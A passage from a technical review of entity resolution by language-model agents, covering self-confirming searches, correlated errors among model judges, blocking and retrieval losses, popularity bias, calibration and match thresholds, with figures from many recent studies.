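An agent's first guess can also determine what it finds later. Beránek (2026), in *Constraining the Commit Boundary*, calls this "apparent verification". The agent adopts a wrong identity, perhaps from a noisy search result, and writes it into its next query. The search tool then returns pages relevant to that query. Because the pages fit the guess, the agent becomes more confident, even though nothing has tested whether the guess was right. For instance, if the agent has settled on the Bristol Halden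 Foods, consistent details about that firm don't change the odds that the user meant it, because the agent would have found the same details either way.

Beránek proposes a barrier before an agent makes a lasting change to stored identities, such as merging two companies. The agent may use unverified material to plan its next steps, but before the merge a separate process must establish that the evidence supports the claim that the two records describe the same company. Pages that share a query, a source or a chain of copying do not count as independent support. Neither the agent's own confidence nor the absence of a conflict counts as support. If the evidence falls short, the system postpones the merge.

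Beránek has neither built nor tested the proposed barrier. Beránek says it would not stop an agent from forming a wrong guess or searching based on it, and could not detect unrecorded copying. The barrier also covers only changes to stored data, so it would not stop an agent from telling the user that the wrong Halden Foods had dissolved.

Separate agents can repeat the same error by querying the same faulty record. *Beyond coauthorship* (Choi, 2026), a study of collaboration among transport researchers, found that the main entry for "Chen, Long" in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, combined several people. The entry listed more than 490 works and over 120 institutions. If ten agents use it to look up how much one of these people has published, all ten will report the same inflated number.

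Finally, the same cue can mislead several models. Choi asked two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet, whether the two author entries in each of 372 pairs described the same person. The entries in each pair shared a surname, a first initial and at least two co-authors. Each model saw the names, journals, sample paper titles and shared co-authors, and answered "same", "different" or "unsure" with a confidence score. Both answered "same" for 37 pairs, and for seven of these both gave a confidence of at least 0.8. Choi checked the seven by hand and found six correct. In the seventh, the models had matched Jeongheon Kim with Jaeik Kim, who have different Korean given names but work with the same people. Choi attributes both models' error to the shared co-authors.

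Seven cases with one error are too few to estimate an error rate, since the true rate could be below 1% or above 50%. The example does show how a selection rule can weaken a cue. Shared co-authors are good evidence of a match among authors in general, but Choi had chosen only pairs with at least two, so having two in common could not distinguish one researcher from two colleagues.

### How often language models make the same error

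Choi's two models came from one company, so an obvious precaution is to use models from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how much that helps, using hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer somewhat more often, but so did accurate models, even those from different companies.

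Later studies found the same problem in newer models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on judging which of two answers was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of questions, although a statistical model that already allowed for correlated errors predicted 2.3%.

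Correlation also limits what a larger panel can add. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a standard formula from survey sampling to convert a panel of n models into an equivalent number of independent votes:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation would not raise that above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% under independence. Some of these errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer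 and included many items on which those people disagreed.

A majority vote can even do worse than the best model alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

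Using a different kind of checker doesn't guarantee independence. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different type of automated grader and found that the language models repeated nearly all of the other grader's confident errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with published weights on true-or-false claims, and up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Some tests read the models' internal activations instead of their answers. In these, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activations, that share rose slightly.

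Mixing strong and weak models did more to make errors independent in Hossain and colleagues' study. The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight models was only 0.07. Six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent votes, and adding five small models raised this to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone, because the small models were much less accurate.

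These benchmarks did not involve matching names to companies or people, so their rates may not carry over. Shared errors could be more common in entity resolution when a search turns up only one prominent namesake, since two models that both miss the right company have the same wrong one to choose. Shared errors could also mislead software that treats agreement as a sign of reliability. Dasanaike's EnsembleLink has no labelled data to show how far to trust each of its scorers, so it infers their reliability from how well they agree. If most of the scorers made the same mistake, EnsembleLink could give more weight to the ones that were wrong.

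### Second checks that add information

A second check is useful if a wrong company that passed the first check would probably fail the second. An independent identifier can provide such a check. If the user has an invoice from the wholesaler in Leeds, the agent can compare the registration number on it with the number in the registry. The Bristol firm would fail that test however similar its name. The number must come from somewhere other than the record being checked, because a number copied from the Bristol record will always match the Bristol firm. As Beránek points out, the agent also needs evidence that the number belongs to the company. Choi found that OpenAlex sometimes attaches the wrong ORCID, a researcher's personal identifying number, to an author.

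An independent source can also help. The wholesaler's own website, or a call to the number on the invoice, does not depend on how a directory matched its records. Checking a different publisher is not enough, because both publishers may have copied the same database.

The agent can also search for evidence against the match. In the example with dependent sectors, the record that fits the user's description has a 0.55 probability of being the right one. Suppose the wholesaler is certainly in the registry and the agent searches all of it for other companies that agree on name, city and sector. If it finds none, the probability rises to 0.82. If it finds one, the probability falls to 0.45, and the agent can ask the user a specific question.

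Gorbett and colleagues describe a related test that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. They ask two models separately about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. An agent's developer could adapt this by asking each model whether the Leeds record describes the user's supplier and, on a separate occasion, whether the Bristol record does. The test would miss cases in which both models accept Bristol and reject Leeds. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests of model answers, contradictions revealed 30% to 78% of shared errors, depending on the dataset and models. To catch the rest, the agent would need a fact that distinguishes the two companies. For example, a supplier that sent an invoice last week is unlikely to be the company that dissolved last year.

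## Retrieval experiments: which candidates reach the comparison

A detail that distinguishes the Leeds wholesaler from the Bristol firm helps only if the agent has retrieved the right record. Retrieval, called blocking in record linkage, selects the candidates for comparison. Large files make this step unavoidable, since two files of a million records each form 10¹² pairs. Comparing them all would take more than 11 days at a million pairs a second, and using a language model at a hundredth of a cent per pair would cost $100 million.

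Suppose a project compares only records from the same postcode area. With 10,000 areas of equal size, each area holds 100 records from either file, so 10,000 × 100 × 100 = 10⁸ pairs remain. Moslemi, Balamurugan and Milani (2024), in *Evaluating Blocking Biases in Entity Matching*, define three measures for judging such a rule. If P is the set of all pairs, M the set of true matches and C the set of candidate pairs that the rule keeps, then

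reduction ratio = 1 − |C| / |P|

pair completeness = |C ∩ M| / |M|

pairs quality = |C ∩ M| / |C|.

The postcode rule has a reduction ratio of 99.99%. If the files contain a million true matches and 5% of them have different postcodes in the two files, pair completeness is 95%. Pairs quality is only 0.95%, so the matcher must reject about 99 of every 100 pairs it receives.

A high reduction ratio is easy to achieve. Moslemi and colleagues ran eight blocking methods on seven public datasets, and all but two of the 56 results had a reduction ratio above 96%. Pair completeness ranged from 51% to 100%. On a dataset of songs sold by iTunes and Amazon, a method that grouped records by the endings of their words removed 99.99% of the pairs but lost about half of the true matches.

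### How each method loses a match

Blocking methods differ mainly in which kinds of variation they tolerate. Several use embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes from a text so that similar texts get similar numbers.

| Method | Which records it compares | A typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact key | Those with the same postcode, or the same first word in the name | A company that has moved, or a typing error in the key |
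| Phonetic key | Those whose names have the same sound code, such as Halden and Holden | "Alden Foods", because the common Soundex code keeps the first letter |
| Q-grams | Those that share short runs of letters, such as "hald" | A legal name with different wording |
| Sorted neighbourhood | Those within a few places of each other in a sorted list | "The Halden Foods Company", which sorts under T |
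| Locality-sensitive hashing | Those that fall into the same bucket under random functions that favour similar records | A true match whose two records look only moderately alike |
| Nearest neighbours | Those with the closest embeddings | Two names that the model never learned to connect |

Locality-sensitive hashing is the least intuitive of these. *In-context Clustering-based Entity Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to put similar embeddings in the same bucket with high probability. A common version for text works on runs of letters. Let s be the number of runs that two names share, divided by the number that appear in either. One can construct a random function that gives both names the same value with probability s. The program joins r such values into a key and gives each record b keys. Two records then share at least one bucket with probability

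1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ.

With r = 5 and b = 20, the program compares a pair with s = 0.8 more than 99.9% of the time, but a pair with s = 0.3 only about 5% of the time. It therefore almost always compares a slightly misspelt name with its match, but usually misses a heavily abbreviated one.

Projects often run several methods and take the union of their candidates. A postcode key and a telephone key that each miss 5% of the true matches would together miss 0.25% if their misses were independent, but they tend to miss the same companies because a company that moves may change its postcode and telephone number at once.

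*Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (Gupta, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which the task was to link US government suppliers to their parent companies among 114,230 entities, which form 6.5 billion pairs. Nearest neighbours did best of the seven methods, with a pair completeness (the share of true links included among the candidates) of 72.5% from 1.8 million candidate pairs. Sorted neighbourhood found 71.2% of the links and a phonetic key 61.3%. The union of all seven methods had 13.1 million candidate pairs but found only 76.2%. If the methods had missed links independently, the union would have missed about 0.1% of them rather than 23.8%.

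Most of the losses were links between names with no distinctive word in common, such as Heico and its subsidiary Blue Aerospace. The union found 6.8% of these, and no single method reached 3%. A parent and its subsidiary are different entities, so Gupta's figures don't apply to ordinary entity resolution, in which most true matches look alike. But a shop's trading name and legal name can also have no distinctive word in common. Gupta argues that the missing evidence has to come from outside the records, such as from ownership filings.

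### Whose records go missing

Blocking can also lose more of one group's true matches than another's. Moslemi and colleagues measured this as the difference in pair completeness between a minority and a majority group in each dataset. The largest gap was 18 percentage points, from a method based on word endings that kept 85% of the majority's true matches and 67% of the minority's. When they simulated a matcher that makes no mistakes, the final results had the same 18-point gap.

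The "minority" in that case consisted of Microsoft products in a catalogue. Only two of the seven datasets had groups like those in debates about fairness. In a dataset of research papers, pair completeness was higher for papers with a female author's name than for the rest, by about one point at most. In a dataset of restaurants, every method kept all the matches for Asian restaurants, but there were only ten. The study therefore shows that blocking can create a gap that no later step repairs, but it provides little evidence about which people are disadvantaged.

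Moslemi and colleagues also found that the method with the best overall pair completeness on the song data still had a gap of 7.5 points between groups, so a good average doesn't guarantee equal treatment. When they hid the attribute that defined the group, the gap usually grew, probably because that attribute had helped bring the minority's records together.

### A search as a block

An agent's search query is also a blocking key. If the agent sees only the top ten results from a registry of a million records, the reduction ratio is 99.999%. For a single request, pair completeness is either 100% or zero, depending on whether the results include the right record. A linkage project can measure pair completeness on a labelled sample before relying on a blocking rule, but an agent writes a new query each time, and its developer may never learn how often the search left out the right record.

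The wording of the query can also favour the wrong entity. Someone who wants to know whether a shop is closing may search for its name and the word "closing". Only a shop that is closing is likely to have a page that matches, so the search favours a namesake that is closing. The false closing notice for Anna Mae's in Ontario is consistent with this, although the published accounts don't establish what Google's system retrieved.

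If the right record is missing from the search results, the agent compares only wrong ones, and one of them still ranks first. Suppose a search for the Leeds wholesaler returns two other companies with the same name, one in Leeds that sells restaurant furniture and one in Bristol that sells food wholesale. With the rarer name and the probabilities used earlier, the odds of being the right company are 0.09 to 1 for the Leeds furniture company and 0.043 to 1 for the Bristol wholesaler, or about 8% and 4%. A system that assumes one of its candidates must be right divides 100% between them and gives the Leeds furniture company 68%. The error comes from the search rather than the comparison, because the same system would have given the right record 98% if it had been on the list.

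*Beyond Single-Negative Preference* (2026) tested a system that links names in historical documents to Wikidata, a public database of entities. For names that had an entry, retrieval found it 83% to 89% of the time, depending on the dataset. For names that had none, retrieval correctly returned nothing only 17% to 41% of the time, and often returned a plausible entity instead.

Retrieval can also miss necessary information within a single document. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026), which tested recent models including GPT-6-astra, found that searches of contracts returned the definition needed to answer a question only 29% to 44% of the time. An answer could therefore fit every passage the model saw and still be wrong for the contract as a whole.

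### Popular namesakes

Retrievers systematically miss some entities more often than others. In *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP*, Chen, Gudipati and colleagues (2021) built a test from names that several Wikipedia subjects share. For example, "Abe Lincoln" can mean the president or a jazz trombonist. A retriever that always returned the president would do well on most questions about "Abe Lincoln", so they also included a question about what instrument Abe Lincoln plays. They called each group of questions about one name an AmbER set, for "ambiguous entity retrieval", and collected about 7,300 of them. Every question contained enough information to identify the right subject.

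All four retrievers did worse on the less popular subjects. On questions about people, the best one ranked the right page first 77% of the time for the most popular person with each name and 59% of the time for others who shared it. An older keyword method did so 28% and 7% of the time, respectively. Overall, Chen and colleagues report that retrievers were about twice as likely to fetch a wrong document for the less popular namesake. They suggest that popular subjects have longer pages, which would help them even in a keyword search that doesn't take popularity into account.

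Chen and colleagues traced the fault to retrieval with two further checks. When they gave a language model the right page, its accuracy on one task was 85% for popular people and 84% for less popular people. They also asked seven people to choose among three pages with the same name. The seven were right at least 98% of the time, compared with 80% or less for the retrievers.

The systems in that test are now five years old, but newer retrievers still do worse on obscure entities. In *RPDR*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often the top ten passages contained the answer to a question. NV-Embed, a large embedding model, succeeded for 90% of questions about frequently mentioned entities and 55% of questions about rare ones. BM25, a standard keyword formula that favours documents containing the query's rarer words, succeeded for 63% of the questions about rare entities. On a second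 dataset, the two did equally well on rare entities. These figures measure popularity bias more directly than confusion between namesakes, because the questions were not chosen for shared names and a passage can contain the right answer by accident.

Training can reduce the problem. Zhang and colleagues trained a smaller embedding model on synthetic questions about rare entities, which raised its success rate on those entities from 52% to 75%. The model also improved slightly on frequent entities but still performed worse on them than NV-Embed. It still did poorly on unusual spellings, so the researchers suggest sending those queries to BM25 instead.

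In *With Argus Eyes*, Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) tried to identify in advance which entities a retriever would miss. They placed each entity among 799 unrelated ones and searched with queries about things connected to it, such as an architectural style for a church. Contriever, a widely used embedding model, ranked the average entity in the top 50 for only about 11% of its queries, compared with 6% for random selection. Other models did much better, but each still consistently missed some entities. A simple statistical model could partly predict which ones from their embeddings alone. Adding background from Wikipedia to the documents about those entities modestly improved the rankings, but a small wholesaler with no Wikipedia page would need background from another source.

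Some misses occur because the query and the document use different forms of a name. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) found that embedding models score a document higher when it spells a name exactly as the query does than when it uses a legitimate variant, such as "US" for "United States". An agent that searches for a company by its trading name will therefore tend to retrieve namesakes ahead of filings that list the right company under its legal name.

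It is less clear how much popularity affects the choice once the right candidate has been retrieved. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that models prefer famous wrong answers when all the wrong answers are more famous than the right one. But any mistake in that test meant choosing a more famous answer, so the reported correlation can't distinguish a preference for famous answers from ordinary error.

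### Research papers with the same name

The most detailed recent evidence on shared names comes from the titles of research papers. Many AI papers have titles that begin with a short name and a colon. Ning, Li and Kong (2026) collected 144,523 of these papers from the arXiv preprint server for *"PRISM" Is Not All You Need*. Of these, 28,152 (19.5%) shared their name with at least one other paper. PRISM alone was the name used in 148 papers, on subjects from cell images to AI safety. Two papers on different topics were more than four times as likely to share a name in 2026 as in 2020–2022.

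Ning and colleagues then searched for 1,400 papers with shared names and 1,400 with unique names, matched on year, field and title length. Each query consisted of the name and three words from the paper's abstract. BM25, searching titles only, ranked the right paper first for 85.1% of the unique names but only 59.4% of the shared ones. It ranked the right paper in the top ten for 87.7% of the shared names, so an agent that read ten results and always chose the right paper when it was there would have failed on about one request in eight. With a small embedding model in place of BM25, the agent would have failed on more than half of the requests.

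They also gave the ranking methods only the papers that shared the name, to test choosing within that group separately from finding it. With the name alone, BM25 ranked the right paper first 30.8% of the time, and adding the three extra words raised this to 70.6%. DeepSeek-Flash, a language model given the same words and all the titles in the group, reached 89.2%. An embedding model with access to abstracts as well as titles reached 93.6%.

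These results are probably optimistic, because the three words came from the target's own abstract. For one PRISM paper they were "cytoplasmic", "perinuclear" and "lymphoblastic", which point precisely to a study of blood cells. A user who half remembers the paper might offer "cells" and "images". The index also contained the text the clues came from, which raised the 93.6% figure further. The right paper was always in the group, so the test doesn't measure how often a model would pick a namesake if the right paper were missing.

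Extra words helped less when papers with the same name were also on the same topic. Among names that belonged to exactly two papers, BM25 chose correctly 80.0% of the time when the other paper was on a different topic and 66.9% when it was on the same one. The small embedding model chose correctly 85.9% and 61.0% of the time, respectively. Only 59 of these targets shared a topic with the other paper, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction is expected. For example, two papers called AutoInit both propose ways to set a neural network's starting weights. A query that mentioned "vanishing", "exploding" and "initialization" described their shared goal, and three of the methods chose the wrong paper. DeepSeek-Flash chose the right one from the same two titles.

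### What a wider search can fix

An agent that retrieves more candidates is less likely to leave out the right one, but the gain soon levels off. *Linking Cryptoasset Attribution Tags to Knowledge Graph Entities* (2025) found that retrieving five candidates instead of one raised recall considerably, while further candidates added little. *AgentMap* (2026), which matches medical and food concepts across databases, found that going from five to 15 hardly improved the search for equivalent concepts. The longer list also lowered overall accuracy, because it gave the model more chances to pick a wrong broader concept.

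That result used a model from 2024, and stronger models may cope better with long lists. In the arXiv study, DeepSeek-Flash ranked whole groups of namesakes, some with more than 100 titles. A common compromise is to retrieve many candidates, then have a second, cheaper model shorten the list. *LELA* (2026) reports that this cut the list to less than a sixth of its length on one dataset and kept 98% of the right entities that retrieval had found. On a scientific dataset the second model kept only 63%, so shortening the list can add to the losses from retrieval.

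Some of the extra candidates are also more likely than others to cause false matches. In Gupta's tests, one text-matching method wrongly accepted almost none of the randomly chosen pairs, but 4.6% of the unrelated pairs whose names shared a distinctive word. Blocking on names therefore saves a great deal of computation but does little to prevent false matches, because it removes the pairs that hardly any matcher would confuse and keeps the pairs with similar names.

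Selecting candidates by name also makes the name less useful for telling them apart, just as Choi's choice of author pairs with shared co-authors did for co-authorship. Once every candidate is called Halden Foods, the decision depends on the city, the sector and any other details the user supplied. *Fast Bayesian Record Linkage With Record-Specific Disagreement Parameters* (2020) describes the same problem in historical records. In blocks dominated by common names, the records of so many unrelated people agreed by coincidence that the standard method sometimes could not identify any matches.

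Added context is more useful than a longer list when the namesakes differ in something the user knows. Adding "Leeds" to the query will often bring the right company into the top ten and push the Bristol firm down. But it can also exclude the right company if its record has an old address or none. An agent can reduce that risk by running two searches, one with the context and one with the name alone. The second also gives it a rough count of the namesakes. Ning and colleagues similarly recommend that search tools show everything that shares a name and then use context to rank it.

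Even two careful searches can miss a record filed under an unrelated legal name, so some linkage projects have clerks search separately for missed matches. An agent with a good list of candidates must still judge whether the best one is good enough to act on. In one experiment with agents, supplying candidates did not by itself reduce actions on the wrong entity.

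## Matching experiments: confidence scores and thresholds

Suppose a search for the Leeds wholesaler has returned ten records. A developer can have a language model compare them with the request in three ways. In pairwise matching, the model reads the request alongside one record at a time and answers whether they describe the same company. This takes ten calls and may match the request to two different companies. In selection, the model reads all ten records together and picks one or none, which takes one call and lets it compare companies that share a name side by side. In grouping, the model sorts a set of records into companies, which suits someone cleaning a database better than an agent with a single request.

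A bare "yes" gives the agent no way to tell a strong match from a weak one, so developers also want a match score. They can get one from the model's token probabilities. Before a model writes a word, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, asked models for a single word, YES or NO, and calculated

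match score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO)).

Another option is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. A third is to ask the same question several times and count the answers. Han and colleagues used this third method with two Claude models, whose token probabilities they could not obtain. With three samples per question, the score can take only four values.

### Calibration

A match score is calibrated if it agrees with how often the records really match. Among pairs with scores near 0.8, about 80% should be true matches. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts N pairs into bins by score and compares each bin's average score, s, with its share of true matches, m. If bin b holds n of the pairs, then

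ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |s_b − m_b|.

Kamsteeg, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching*, measured the calibration of RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019 that they trained to match products, citations, songs and companies. The expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.004 on citations to 0.055 on companies, so even on companies the scores were off by only 5.5 percentage points on average. Most of the error was overconfidence.

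Temperature scaling, which divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant chosen on labelled data, cut the expected calibration error by up to 24%. A constant of 2, for example, turns a score of 0.99 into 0.91. But scaling leaves the order of the pairs unchanged, so a namesake that scored higher than the right record still does.

A low ECE can also hide large errors on namesakes, because ECE weights each bin by its size. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pairs are close namesakes with scores of 0.95, and only 20 of them are true matches. If every other score is perfectly calibrated and falls in another bin, the ECE is 0.01 × 0.75, or 0.0075. That looks excellent, although four in five of these confident matches are false. In Kamsteeg and colleagues' product data, the average ECE was 0.019, while the error in the worst bin averaged 0.93. Few pairs fell into such bins, so the second figure is noisy, but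 namesakes are also a small share of most datasets. Kamsteeg and colleagues also note that if half the pairs matched, a model could get an ECE of zero by giving every pair a score of 0.5. Good calibration therefore doesn't show that a model can tell companies apart.

### Tests on namesakes

Jang, Kim and Ko (2026) built a test for this in *HELEA*, using Wikidata and a similar database, DBpedia. In the standard test, 82% of the true matches have identical names and the non-matches seldom do, so comparing names is enough to do well. They added 15,000 pairs of different entities, nearly all with identical names, such as the play and the film *Romeo and Juliet*. A program that accepted identical names as matches was right on only 41% of the new test's pairs.

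No threshold could reliably separate true matches from namesakes when the matcher compared only names. Typical similarity scores were about 0.9999 for namesakes and 0.96 for true matches, some of which had different spellings, so raising the threshold would have removed true matches first. BERT-INT, a more elaborate matcher, ranked the right entity first 93% of the time when the candidates included a namesake, but was right on only 63% of pairs when it had to accept or reject each one. An agent could use such a matcher to choose between two records, but not to recognise that both were wrong.

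Jang and colleagues got much better results when they gave a language model, Gemma 4 31B, facts connected to each entity. The model scored ten candidates in one prompt, and the researchers combined its scores with those of an embedding model. The combined system was right on 97% of pairs. Its precision and recall imply that it accepted about 2.6% of the non-matches. On a second test, where the facts were sparser and every non-match had an identical name, it accepted about 6.4% of them.

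In *When Names Cross Scripts*, Chen and Zhang (2026) found a similar effect with people from the Mongol world, including two different women whose names are both written Oghul Qaimish. Five models each judged five such pairs. From the names alone, the models got none of the 25 judgments right, although Chen and Zhang counted refusals to decide as failures even when they were reasonable. With descriptions from historical sources, the models got 24 right and refused to decide once.

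Names can also outweigh better evidence. On a larger set of pairs, Qwen3-8B, the smallest of those models, was right 94% of the time when given only the descriptions and 88% of the time when also given the names. Adding the names made it merge ten pairs of people it had correctly kept apart. The overall drop could be due to chance, but the larger models all improved when given the names.

A date of birth can settle many cases that a name can't. Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, gave three open-weight models a bank's written policy and asked them to review invented customers whose names resembled those on sanctions lists. A fixed rule cleared customers only if their dates of birth conflicted with the list, and it wrongly sent 18% of the innocent ones to an investigator. The models wrongly sent between 0.4% and 12.5%, because they could also clear customers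 whose surnames were different. But they also cleared about 2% of the people who really were on the lists. When one model made this mistake, its explanation usually contradicted its decision by correctly describing the name as a variant and the date of birth as compatible.

Headline scores often don't show how a matcher treats non-matches. On Smith and colleagues' sanctions data, Claude 3 Haiku had an F1 of 93%, but their counts imply that it accepted about half of the non-matching pairs. GPT-5 Nano had an F1 of 95% and accepted 29%. Claude Opus 4.5 had about the same F1 as GPT-5 Nano and accepted only 2.6%, but it missed 8% of the true matches. Results also depend on how difficult the pairs are. *BEACON* (2026) reports that matchers did worse on product data as the share of difficult pairs rose from 20% to 80%, although larger language models seemed somewhat less affected.

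### Ranking well but accepting too much or too little

A matcher can make errors because it can't distinguish matches from non-matches, or because it requires too much or too little evidence before answering "same". *Same Entity, Different Script* (Gopal, Patil and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes by asking models whether two names belonged to one person. When the names were in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi and Marathi, and the question was in Marathi, Qwen2.5-7B recognised only 8.5% of the true matches and rejected almost every non-match. Its scores still ranked most true matches above most non-matches.

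Gopal and colleagues then used labelled pairs to choose a constant and added it to every score. On separate test pairs, the share of true matches accepted rose from 6% to 81%, while false matches rose from 1% to 5%. Another model, Gemma-2-2b, had the opposite bias, accepting about three quarters of the non-matches. Models from the same company can also differ in this way. On the 372 pairs of author entries that Choi tested, Claude Haiku answered "same" 42 times and Claude Sonnet 154 times.

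### How a growing profile changes the decision

The amount of evidence a model requires for a match can also change as it processes more records. Software that links records one at a time often gives the model all the records already linked to a company and has it decide whether a new one belongs with them. An agent does something similar if it keeps a file on Halden Foods and adds each page it finds. Han and colleagues tested whether the size of such a profile affects the model's answer.

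Han and colleagues used supplier records from French public procurement, where a registry number, the SIREN, identifies each legal entity. They chose the 266 firms that had at least 17 records. For each firm, they showed a model 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 records that they described as verified, and asked whether one further record belonged to the same firm. The models saw each record's name, city and postcode, but not its SIREN. The further record was either a genuine one that the researchers had held back or one of two records from other firms with similar names. They kept the further record the same as they increased the number of verified records.

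The table compares profiles of one record and sixteen records. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a random true match scores higher than a random non-match, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The Claude figures come from a random sample of 100 of the firms.

| Model | False matches accepted, 1 → 16 records | True matches accepted, 1 → 16 records | AUC, 1 → 16 records |
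|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.8% → 25.0% | 22.6% → 58.6% | 0.70 → 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.1% → 37.6% | 22.2% → 86.1% | 0.70 → 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.5% → 36.8% | 18.4% → 87.6% | 0.72 → 0.80 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15.4% → 33.8% | 42.5% → 81.2% | 0.72 → 0.80 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 4.1% → 17.7% | 14.3% → 44.4% | 0.70 → 0.75 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.4% → 24.1% | 2.6% → 62.4% | 0.70 → 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.5% → 24.5% | 11% → 71% | Not reported |
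| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.0% → 22.0% | 0% → 53% | Not reported |

False matches rose by 13.5 to 32.3 percentage points in the six open-weight models, and by 24.0 and 22.0 points in Sonnet and Haiku. The extra records made the models more likely to accept both true and false matches, which Han and colleagues call a shift of the decision criterion. If the records had mainly helped the models distinguish the firms, true matches would have risen without so many more false ones. When Han and colleagues raised the threshold for sixteen records to bring false matches back to the one-record level, Qwen2.5-32B found 10.7% of the true matches, compared with 18.0% from one record. Only Qwen3-32B clearly found more than it had from one record.

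Repeating one record sixteen times produced no comparable rise, so longer prompts were not the cause. Han and colleagues suggest that each new record adds features that a namesake might share, such as a city, a legal form or a word in the name, while the namesake's distinguishing features stay the same. When given the full profile, three models accepted namesakes that they rejected when shown each of the sixteen records separately. Mistral-24B accepted 24.1% of the namesakes when given the full profile, but matched only 7.3% to any single record in it. Sonnet's false matches also rose, from 4.5% to 25.0%, when it could reason before answering.

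Han and colleagues found that one false match made the next more likely. They took a profile of four genuine records, replaced one with a record from a similarly named firm, and asked models whether another record from that second firm belonged to the profile. Qwen2.5-32B accepted it 55.1% of the time, compared with 30.8% for the clean profile, and the other open models showed increases of 16 to 32 points. The increases were smaller in the Claude models, and Sonnet's was statistically clear only when it reasoned first. If an agent's file on the Leeds wholesaler already contains a page about the Bristol firm, the agent is more likely to accept the next Bristol page.

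*Entity Resolution in Practice* (2026) describes software in which single weak links chained hundreds of unrelated records into one group. Comparing representative records again before each merge gave the best results on four of the paper's six datasets. Han and colleagues instead checked the members of a group after they had joined, which took about a quarter more model calls and did not improve the results.

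The effect of profile size disappeared in a second dataset, of Czech and Bulgarian suppliers with full addresses. One record was usually enough to identify the company, and false matches changed by between −9.3 and +2.0 points as the profile grew. Adding street addresses to the French records did not remove the effect, probably because many of those records described different branches of one firm. In the Czech and Bulgarian data, models given a single record still wrongly accepted 42% to 57% of the 60 non-matches with the most similar names. One wrong record in the profile still made models more likely to accept others from the same wrong company.

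The shift appeared in pairwise matching and in selection between two groups, where false matches rose by 22 to 43 points. In grouping, models instead left the new record out of its own company's group more often as the set grew.

### Setting a threshold on labelled data

The same score can mean different things in different systems, so developers need labelled examples to choose a threshold. *FIRME* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 score registry entries against names from investor calls. At a threshold of 0.7, human checkers judged 85.0% of the accepted matches correct. Raising the threshold to 0.8 increased that figure to 94.5% but reduced the share of names matched from 41.7% to 35.5%. *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges* (Huang, Pei and Wang, 2026) matched card-payment descriptions to merchants and accepted answers with a stated confidence of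 at least 0.7. One model, Muse Glimmer 30B, was right on 97.9% of the matches it accepted. The two tasks differ, but in both, an agent that took the 0.7 threshold to mean that accepted matches had a 70% chance of being right would have underestimated their accuracy.

To set a threshold for a required precision, a developer labels a sample of the candidates that the agent's own searches return. The developer then counts the true and false matches each threshold would accept and chooses the lowest threshold that meets the requirement, because it keeps the most true matches.

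The table uses an invented sample of 1,000 candidates, 400 of them true matches. The last column keeps the same acceptance rates for matches and non-matches but assumes that only one candidate in ten is a true match.

| Threshold | True matches accepted | False matches accepted | Recall | Precision in the sample | Precision if 1 in 10 match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 380 | 60 | 95% | 86% | 51% |
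| 0.80 | 360 | 24 | 90% | 94% | 71% |
| 0.90 | 340 | 14 | 85% | 96% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 320 | 6 | 80% | 98% | 90% |
| 0.99 | 240 | 2 | 60% | 99% | 95% |

If the developer requires a precision of 95%, the sample supports a threshold of 0.90, but with 14 errors among 354 accepted matches, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 93% to 98%. A stricter requirement needs more labels, because even 300 accepted matches without an error would be compatible with a false-match share of about 1%. The developer can send candidates just below the threshold to the user or a clerk, as in Fellegi and Sunter's three-way rule.

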